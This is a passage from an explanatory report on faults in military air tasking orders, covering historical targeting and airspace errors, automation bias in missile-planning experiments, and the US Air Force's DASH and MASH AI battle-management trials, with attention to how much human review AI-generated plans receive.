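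The air tasking order contributed little to the error, because it could only pass on the coordinates it received. Afterwards, the agencies set up faster procedures for urgent database updates, began reporting when embassies moved, and planned to ask foreign governments for the locations of their buildings in future wars. In his testimony, *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (Hamre, 1999), the deputy defence secretary also promised changes to the targeting procedures. The better lists would help protect embassies, but to protect other buildings the agencies also had to improve how they located targets.

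### Two orders for one airspace

During the same campaign, the United States kept some of its missions, including those of its stealth bombers, in a US-only order, while other aircraft flew from NATO's order. This protected secrets, but staff who could see only one order could not compare it with the other. Unlike the other three cases, which are accidents, this one is a hazard in how commanders organised the work.

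Suppose the NATO order has 300 missions and the American one has 20. The NATO staff can compare 44,850 pairs of missions and the American staff can compare 190. Another 6,000 pairs, about 12 per cent of the total, consist of one mission from each order, and nobody can check them without seeing both orders. Each order may therefore pass every validity check even though a bomber in one crosses a refuelling track in the other at the same height and time.

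A small team with access to both orders can look for conflicts between them. The American staff could also reserve a block of airspace in the shared airspace control order without explaining its purpose, so that NATO's software would detect an overlap and allied planners would move their aircraft. This would keep aircraft apart, but an allied radar crew would still see a bomber that was not in their tasking order and would need another way to know it was friendly.

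A similar problem arose inside one command in Iraq in 1994. Leveson and colleagues report that the F-16 pilots had the Black Hawks' flight schedules but the F-15 pilots did not. The leader of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 pilots did not fly missions that low, and their leader had made no similar effort.

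The task force commander flew with the F-16s and attended their briefings, where he saw the helicopter schedules and assumed that every squadron received them. He had also travelled in the helicopters and believed that the AWACS crews were tracking them properly. He had checked in person, but the F-16 squadron was the only fighter squadron that had fixed the problem of missing schedules for itself. He would have had to compare two squadrons' papers to find the fault.

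### Information that did not reach the crew

On the night of 17 April 2002, an American F-16 pilot dropped a laser-guided bomb on Canadian soldiers who were training with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a range near Kandahar, Afghanistan. The bomb killed four and wounded eight. The pilot mistook their gunfire for an attack on his flight, and neither he nor his flight leader knew about the exercise. American and Canadian investigators mainly blamed the pilots' conduct.

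The accident shows a fault in the airspace documents only if they should have warned the pilots and did not. For a warning to reach a crew, someone has to enter the range in the ACO, someone has to publish the hours of firing, and the squadron has to include both in its briefing. If the range is missing, the ACO is incomplete. If the range is listed without its hours, the crew may know that it exists but not that soldiers are using it that night. If both are published but the squadron leaves them out of its briefing, headquarters will not find anything wrong by rereading the ACO.

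Automatic deconfliction can make such an omission more likely. Suppose a firing range has a reservation from the ground to 5,000 feet, and two fighters will pass over it at 20,000 feet. The volumes do not overlap, so a program correctly reports no conflict. If the squadron's software then shows crews only the areas that affect their route, it will hide the range. The crew can still see flashes on the ground, though, and may think someone is shooting at them. A useful filter would also show planned firing beneath the route, even where there is no danger of a collision.

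Inquiries into the 1994 shootdown found that the fighter pilots did not know the helicopters were exempt from the rule that fighters went first. Briefings had also simplified the rules of engagement. According to Leveson and colleagues, some pilots did not know that before attacking they had to consider how difficult identification was, whether the other crew might want to defect, and whether the aircraft might be lost or in distress. The full rules existed, so a reviewer who checked only the documents would have found nothing wrong.

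Questioning crews before take-off would test their knowledge of their orders better than collecting signatures. A squadron could ask each pilot which friendly aircraft might already be in the area and where troops would be firing. But knowing a rule does not guarantee that a crew will follow it under pressure. Both F-15 pilots in the 14 April shootdown had read the ACO, including the duty to report an unidentified aircraft. About a week earlier, the air staff had reminded the F-15 detachment's representative of that duty, after another pair of F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off an interception. The pilots on 14 April still did not make the report.

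### Retyping mistakes and obsolete copies

Most faults in an order are probably much more ordinary than these, and even careful typing leaves work for a reviewer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an order has 2,500 missions with eight fields each, and that a typist makes one mistake in every 1,000 fields. Copying the order by hand once would add about 20 errors, and copying it twice, as the staff in Riyadh did in 1991, would add about 40.

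Software can reject a latitude typed as 36 degrees 74 minutes, because a degree has only 60 minutes. But if somebody types 20.41 minutes instead of 20.14, the value is still valid and the target point moves about 500 metres, further than the error in Belgrade. On a map of the whole theatre, the new point looks much like the old one.

Transferring data automatically avoids most of these mistakes. Where people must still type, software can add a check digit, which it calculates from the other digits. With a suitable formula, this detects any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. But it only tests whether the copy matches the original, so the embassy's coordinates would have passed.

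Obsolete copies are harder to detect because every value in them was once correct. Comparing version numbers will show that a planner has Tuesday's target list when the current one is Wednesday's. But a recent document can also contain old facts. The embassy moved in 1996, and the American government's 1997 map still showed it at the old site. USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, a transcript of officials answering reporters' questions, adds that the map showed a building at the new site but did not identify it. The map would have passed a check of its date, so the staff needed to know when somebody had last confirmed the embassy's address.

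Dating each fact in a database would help reviewers choose what to recheck. This might not have been enough in Belgrade, since Tenet says it is impossible to keep such databases current for cities around the world. If most records for a city are more than three years old, a warning about old records would flag almost everything. Staff could limit the work by checking the surroundings of each target shortly before an attack, but they would have to look for new occupants of nearby buildings as well as confirm embassies' old addresses.

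Obsolete copies can also affect the people who are supposed to catch other mistakes. Before going to Turkey, the AWACS crew of April 1994 trained together in a simulator with out-of-date maps and rules of engagement. The exercise's list of friendly aircraft omitted Black Hawks.

### The missing error rate

The CIA, GAO, and Leveson and colleagues do not give an error rate for air tasking orders. Neither do Conner and colleagues in their study of how staffs produce the order, or Collens in his history of TBMCS. Calculating one would require knowing how many entries somebody checked against reliable information and how many turned out to be wrong.

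GAO quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that Provide Comfort had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident before the shootdown. The orders for those days were not necessarily correct. Helicopter crews had routinely used the wrong code, and earlier orders may well have omitted their flight times too. These faults did no visible harm until other safeguards failed on the same day, so counting accidents would greatly underestimate the number of faults.

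The more than 130 mistakes counted in the shootdown would overstate how many errors pass review, because investigators found them by studying one disaster for months, and many were mistakes in training, supervision or flying. Tenet told Congress that NATO had struck many hundreds of targets "with very few errors", but he gave no exact number of targets or errors, and he meant errors in strikes, not in the text of orders.

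The U.S. Air Force researchers who studied the 1991 war came closer to a proper sample. They picked two cases at random and found that the plan and the order disagreed in one. One fault in two cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent, so they would have needed to trace hundreds of missions through every document to get a useful figure.

A staff could estimate how many faults its reviews miss by having two people review the same order separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the faults that the first found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults in the order, it contains about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the reviewers have found 25, so about five remain.

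The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. It will be too low if both reviewers trust the same database. Two people checking the Belgrade target against the existing records could each have reported no faults, and the staff would have had no sign that one remained.

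## Tests and wartime use of faster plan generation

Two reviewers can miss the same fault if they both trust the same database or the program that wrote the plan. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. A planner with this bias may accept an unsuitable weapon because the software suggested it, or overlook a missing escort because the software gave no warning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the bias as well documented in academic research and in studies of real operations.

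A person may agree with a computer because it is right, so agreement alone does not show bias. To measure bias, researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong and whether the person had enough information to notice.

### Experiments with Tomahawk missiles

Engineers often use a ten-level scale to describe how a person and a computer divide their work. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person consents, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the decision. Cummings and Bruni (2009), in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, argue that this scale gives too little attention to who produces the options. They score three roles separately: keeping the process moving, generating possible solutions, and making the final decision. A score of 2 means the person fills the role alone, −2 means the computer does, and 0 means they share it equally.

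Cummings and Bruni use the Patriot air defence system as an example. Its computer detects a target, chooses a response and gives the operator about 15 seconds to veto it before firing. Formally, the operator has more authority over the final decision than the computer. But Patriot missiles have killed three NATO airmen, and they attribute the deaths to operators being unable to tell within 15 seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft.

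Cummings and Bruni also compared three interfaces in an experiment with 20 US Navy personnel who might use this kind of planning tool in service. The participants matched Tomahawk cruise missiles aboard ships and submarines with a set of missions. This is a small version of allocation, without aircrews, tankers or escorts.

| Interface | What the planner saw | What the computer did | Score for generating the plan |
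|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tables of raw data on missiles and missions | Sorted the data, summarised the assignments and flagged incompatible pairs | 1, mostly the person |
| 2 | The same tables, with an automatic matching function | Searched for a plan using criteria that the planner chose and ranked; the planner could then edit it | 0, shared equally |
| 3 | A graphical display without the raw data | Searched for a plan using a smaller choice of criteria | −1, mostly the computer |

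Planners did about equally well with interfaces 1 and 2, with no statistically significant difference between them. They did worse with interface 3. If interface 3 were as good as the others, chance would produce a gap as large as the one with interface 1 in about one in 90 experiments, and a gap as large as the one with interface 2 in about one in 30.

In all three versions, the planner controlled the pace and made the final decision. All three would therefore have satisfied a rule that a human must decide, although one led to worse plans. Cummings and Bruni attribute the worse plans to the computer's larger share of the work in interface 3. The experiment cannot fully support this explanation because interface 3 also replaced the tables with graphics. Cummings and Bruni accept that the visual design and the planners' trust in the software may have affected the results. Either way, a reviewer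 who cannot see the data behind an assignment will have trouble checking it.

In a later article, *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (2010), Cummings and Bruni also compare three ways of sharing a military planning task. They find that none is clearly best across several measures and recommend weighing workload against performance. This is compatible with the earlier result, since interfaces 1 and 2 performed about equally and a design that produces slightly worse plans may still save a tired staff a lot of effort.

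Real staffs also work to deadlines. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested what happens when a deadline becomes harder to meet. They analysed results from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who each planned two Tomahawk strikes, with five minutes for each. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. There were never enough missiles for every mission. Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or use a program that always chose missiles with the right warhead and navigation equipment but usually did not find the best plan.

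Under the tighter deadline, the odds of using the program more were about twice as high. If half the participants would normally have used it, doubling the odds would raise the share to about two-thirds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.42. Plan quality did not change significantly. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to matter, or that the program made up for the lost time. With only 16 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate decline in quality.

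Some participants refused to use the program because they did not know its algorithm and the researchers had told them that its plans were not the best. Others realised afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed but had been too rushed to think of it. The participant who produced the best plan under the tighter deadline trusted the program, ran it again after the new orders and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. His result supports letting software draft a plan that a person then improves, although it is a single case.

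These experiments do not show how often people would catch a faulty plan. In the deadline experiment, the program never chose an incompatible missile, so participants had no such mistake to find. Cummings and Bruni scored the finished plans but did not count how many bad suggestions people accepted. The evidence does show that people turn to software more when they have less time to plan and to check its work.

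### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies wrote planning tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and match them to targets during a battle. The tools proposed courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying out a military task, for a commander to choose from.

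In DASH-2, planners received a list of targets and had to plan strikes on them with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Major General Robert Claude's account of the results. Staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

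Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. General Claude said the faults were subtle, such as not using the right kind of sensor for particular weather. For instance, a plan might send an aircraft whose camera cannot see through the forecast cloud. The aircraft, weapon and target would all be real and available, so a validity check would pass the plan unless somebody had written a rule about cameras and cloud. A reviewer would need to know both the sensor and the forecast to find the fault.

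General Claude attributed the errors to the schedule, which gave the companies only two weeks to write their software. He expected a system built for real use to take longer to develop and make fewer mistakes. Even so, he said that for the foreseeable future people would have to confirm that plans were workable and make the decision.

### Why the published speed-ups differ

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) collects some of the figures that the Air Force and the press have published on how much faster the software was. In one test, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team responsible for the experiments, said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many. In another test, software was "90 percent faster"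 than the American, British and Canadian personnel it competed against.

| Published speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 7 times | Planning speed in DASH-1, as the Air Force reported it |
| 16 times | Speed of recommendations, from the Air Force's "initial insights" |
| 90 per cent | Time to recommend a course of action, against an average of 19 minutes for people |
| About 400 times | Courses of action per minute in DASH-2, as Breaking Defense calculated it |

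The figure of 400 compares the average time per course of action, which was 320 seconds for the staff and 0.8 seconds for the software. But a commander who only wants a set of options to choose from would compare the staff's total of 16 minutes with the software's eight seconds, which makes the software 120 times faster.

If "90 percent faster" means that the time fell by 90 per cent, the software took about 1.9 minutes instead of 19, which is still far longer than eight seconds. Collins does not explain the difference. The problems may have been harder, or the measurement may have included time that people spent operating the software.

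The software generates options at more consistent rates than the speed-ups suggest. Ten options in eight seconds is 4,500 an hour, and the two systems that together produced 6,000 in an hour averaged 3,000 each. Most of the difference between the speed-ups probably comes from what the software was compared with and when timing stopped.

None of the published figures clearly includes the time needed to check the options. If an officer takes two minutes to check each one, the staff in DASH-2 would need 22 minutes to write and check three plans. The software would need eight seconds to generate ten plans, but checking them all would take 20 minutes, so the total would be almost as long. If the officer checked only three of the software's plans, the job would take about six minutes. The software would then be three or four times faster than the staff, which is still useful but much less than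 400 times.

### How many options were valid

The 6,000 solutions amount to about 300 for each problem. At two minutes each, one officer would need ten hours to check the options for a single problem. Nobody would do this in a battle, so the systems ranked their recommendations, and a commander might look at only the top three. The quality of the decision then depends on the ranking as well as the options, because the commander would probably never see a good plan ranked 40th.

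A large number of options is also less of a safeguard than it seems. Some of 300 planners working separately would probably remember to check the weather, but if one program ignores it, all of its options may share the fault. An officer who compares ten of those options may find that they agree and become more confident in a bad assumption. Collins quotes an airman who said that the software explained its ranking in most cases. An explanation helps a reviewer challenge the factors the program used, but it may not reveal those it left out.

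The most favourable evidence for the software comes from the test against the three countries' personnel. Collins reports that 97 per cent of the software's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the personnel's. If this is right, an officer reviewing the software's plans would find far fewer faults than one reviewing a colleague's. The result also fits the claim that the software in DASH-1 made no more mistakes than people did.

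The 97 per cent figure calls for some caution because Collins took it from a magazine's account of an Air Force statement, and does not say how many plans the Air Force scored, who scored them or what counted as valid. It is also surprising that trained personnel would fail more than half the time. The problems were hypothetical, so unfamiliar rules or tools may have made the participants do worse than they would in their normal jobs.

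General Claude's remarks do not necessarily contradict this result. He was speaking about DASH-2 in September 2025, when the third experiment had just begun, and the higher score may come from a different test. Ohlund's statement that the experiments produced no AI hallucinations is also compatible with General Claude's account, because a plan can fail without containing a hallucination such as an invented aircraft or airfield.

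Even a validity rate of 97 per cent would leave about nine bad options among 300. If errors were independent, a set of three options would have about a 9 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. An officer who has checked 30 good plans in a row may reasonably expect the next one to be good, which makes automation bias hard to distinguish from experience.

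### Courses of action and complete orders

These results cover only a small part of what an air tasking order contains. An Air Force captain quoted by Collins describes a typical difficult problem as finding one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link to connect them. A complete order requires this for hundreds of missions at once, along with details such as call signs and refuelling slots.

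Good answers to separate problems may not work together. For example, the best option for each of 20 targets might depend on the same jamming aircraft. A staff that keeps three good options for every target can combine them in about 3.5 billion ways (3²⁰), and many combinations may use more fuel or aircraft than the force has. Castro's model and DARPA's RSPACE program addressed the problem of finding a combination that works. The DASH results do not show that software can solve this problem in seconds.

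Proposing options is also only one part of planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them and choosing one. Planners use war games, simulations and risk assessments to see how each course of action might fail. Published accounts of DASH mainly describe how quickly options were developed and ranked, so they don't show how long a thorough analysis would take. Park and colleagues find that public evaluations of complete systems are still scarce, because governments keep them secret and companies protect their designs.

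In 2026 the Air Force combined several of the tools in a follow-up called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, describes two weeks of work in Las Vegas by six company teams and one military software team. Their tools covered three decisions:

- identifying something that might need action, such as an enemy launcher
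- matching it with a suitable aircraft, weapon or other means of acting against it
- generating courses of action for the battle.

The Air Force Research Laboratory supplied a program that let the companies' tools exchange data. The Air Force hopes to replace individual tools as better ones appear, without rebuilding the whole system. Members of the Space Force also took part, because the problems combined air operations with space, cyber and other operations. Air battle managers cannot order space or cyber operations themselves, so the software prepared options for commanders who can.

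Linking the tools lets an early mistake spread to later steps. If the first tool mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, the second may choose a weapon well suited to destroying a launcher, and the third may write a sound plan for delivering it. If three tools were each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 91 per cent of the time. MASH was testing something important, because most of TBMCS's persistent problems were at the connections between systems. But Edwards gives no figures for speed or validity, and the Air Force's report that the tools worked together does not show how many of their plans were sound.

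### The proposal to automate the whole order

In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco made a broader proposal for software to allocate the aircraft and then produce the air tasking order, the airspace control order and the special instructions. Allocation would take a few hours, mostly for review. Production would become a "push-button operation" that took only as long as the staff needed to review and approve the documents. Review would then take up most of the remaining time, and people who no longer had to copy details or search spreadsheets could do it.

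The strongest precedent Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer is the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and other data to help staffs choose targets. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using the system could do targeting work that had needed 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

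This comparison covers the number of staff but not how many mistakes they made. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each is responsible for 100 times as many. The software may save most of the labour by finding and sorting information, so the remaining staff could still have enough time to think about each target, but the figure does not show whether they do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also acknowledge that the Army's targeting process is simpler than the air tasking cycle, because artillery does not need tankers, escorts or qualified aircrews.

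Automation is expected to bring faster planning, smaller staffs and more attention to review. Suppose ten people now spend four hours writing an order and two hours checking it, and software cuts the writing to a few minutes. A commander can divide the saved time among issuing the order sooner, reducing the staff and checking the order more carefully, but each saved hour can go to only one of these.

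| What the commander does with the saved time | People | Hours of checking | Total staff-hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed yet | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Spends it all on review | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sends the order out four hours earlier | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Sends it out earlier and halves the team | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The same software could therefore triple the amount of checking or cut it in half. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still needs. There is already pressure to check less, because commanders have complained for decades that the air tasking cycle is too slow, and nobody publishes figures that would let them see the harm from checking too little.

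Faster planning could also give staff more to check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software to work out how late targets affect the rest of the plan and offer a revised one. This would help a commander react to events, but each revision could move tankers and escorts for missions that the staff had already approved. The staff might then spend the hours saved in writing the order on checking its revisions.

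Automated planning may also lead officers to cross-check less. Military officers learn to confirm information from more than one source, and software that puts all the sources on one screen should make this easier. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will instead assume that the system "already cross-checks everything". That assumption would be harder to resist because it would be partly true. A program may compare every refuelling time with the tanker's schedule without confirming with the squadron that its pilots are qualified to use the weapon.

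They also warn that people who hand more of their thinking to software may become worse at thinking critically. The studies they cite found only a correlation, which could also arise because people who already dislike analysing problems use AI more. For an air operations center, losing practice may be the more concrete danger. Officers who have never built an attack plan themselves may not recognise a bad one, and they would find it hard to take over if the software failed.

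Such failures may come without warning. AI systems can perform badly on data that differs from their training data, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools to detect this automatically are generally lacking. Some programs attach a confidence rating to their output, but wrong output can still get a high rating. A staff that checked only the low-confidence entries would miss those errors.

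To reduce these risks, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow jobs. They also recommend better interfaces, training and certification for users, and continuous testing. These measures are sensible, and the Tomahawk experiments support the focus on interfaces, but none guarantees time for review. Before installing the software, a command could set a minimum review time and require a senior officer to approve any reduction.

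The proposal as a whole remains untested. The comparison with parcel companies makes it plausible that software can do much of the routine work, but whether people will use the time saved to review plans more carefully depends on how commanders behave. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves write that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the organisation also changes who decides, who validates and how people oversee the work.

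### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, soon became the best-known wartime use of AI in targeting. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said they had hit more than 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. By 23 March the total had passed 10,000, according to *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026).

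US aircraft had flown over 10,000 combat flights by the same date, averaging a little more than 400 a day. This is well below the daily sorties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq (about 1,400) and the 1991 Gulf War (2,847), although the earlier figures may include types of flight that the new one leaves out. The campaign therefore seems to have strained the staff's ability to find and approve targets more than its ability to write a very long order.

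Cooper credited AI with helping staff sift large amounts of data in seconds. In the video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said that advanced tools could reduce work that once took hours or even days to seconds. He did not name the tools or the tasks. Reports cited by DefenseScoop identify the Maven Smart System and Claude, Anthropic's language model (not the general of the same name). According to Park and colleagues, the model works within Maven, where it helps analyse intelligence and rank possible targets.

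Analysing intelligence and ranking targets happen early in the air tasking cycle, and none of these accounts claims that AI allocated the aircraft or wrote the daily order. Cooper's remark about hours and seconds refers to unspecified processes, so it cannot show how much faster a complete order became. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say only that news reports and official statements suggest AI made the rapid targeting possible.

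Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. This rules out a system that selects and attacks targets by itself, but it allows very different amounts of human review. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in a minute makes the final decision, just as one who studies a single target for an hour does. The Navy planners in the Tomahawk experiment also made every final decision, including those who produced worse plans with the third interface.

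To judge how well the targets were checked, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed them, how long they had for each one and what information they could see. Cooper gave none of these details. The number of AI suggestions that officers rejected would also help, but a low number could mean either that the software was accurate or that officers trusted it too much. To find out which, someone would have to recheck a sample of the approved targets against independent evidence.

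DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a disagreement over how the military could use the company's technology, and that Anthropic had sued. A planning staff can therefore lose access to a tool for reasons unrelated to its performance. If the tool has already replaced many of the people who used to do the work, the remaining staff may have to choose between slower planning and less thorough checks.

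Two serious accidents happened early in the campaign. On 2 March a Kuwaiti F/A-18 apparently shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, and their crews all ejected safely. On 12 March two KC-135 tankers apparently collided over Iraq. One crashed, killing all six people aboard, and the other landed in Israel with damage. Both accidents were still under investigation when Hadley and colleagues described them in early April, and their account does not connect either one with AI or an error in the air tasking order.

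An order should help to prevent both kinds of accident, because it assigns identification codes and refuelling tracks. But a pilot can misidentify an aircraft or leave an assigned altitude even when the order is correct. Before blaming planning software, investigators would have to find a wrong entry in the order, trace it to the software and show that it contributed to the accident.
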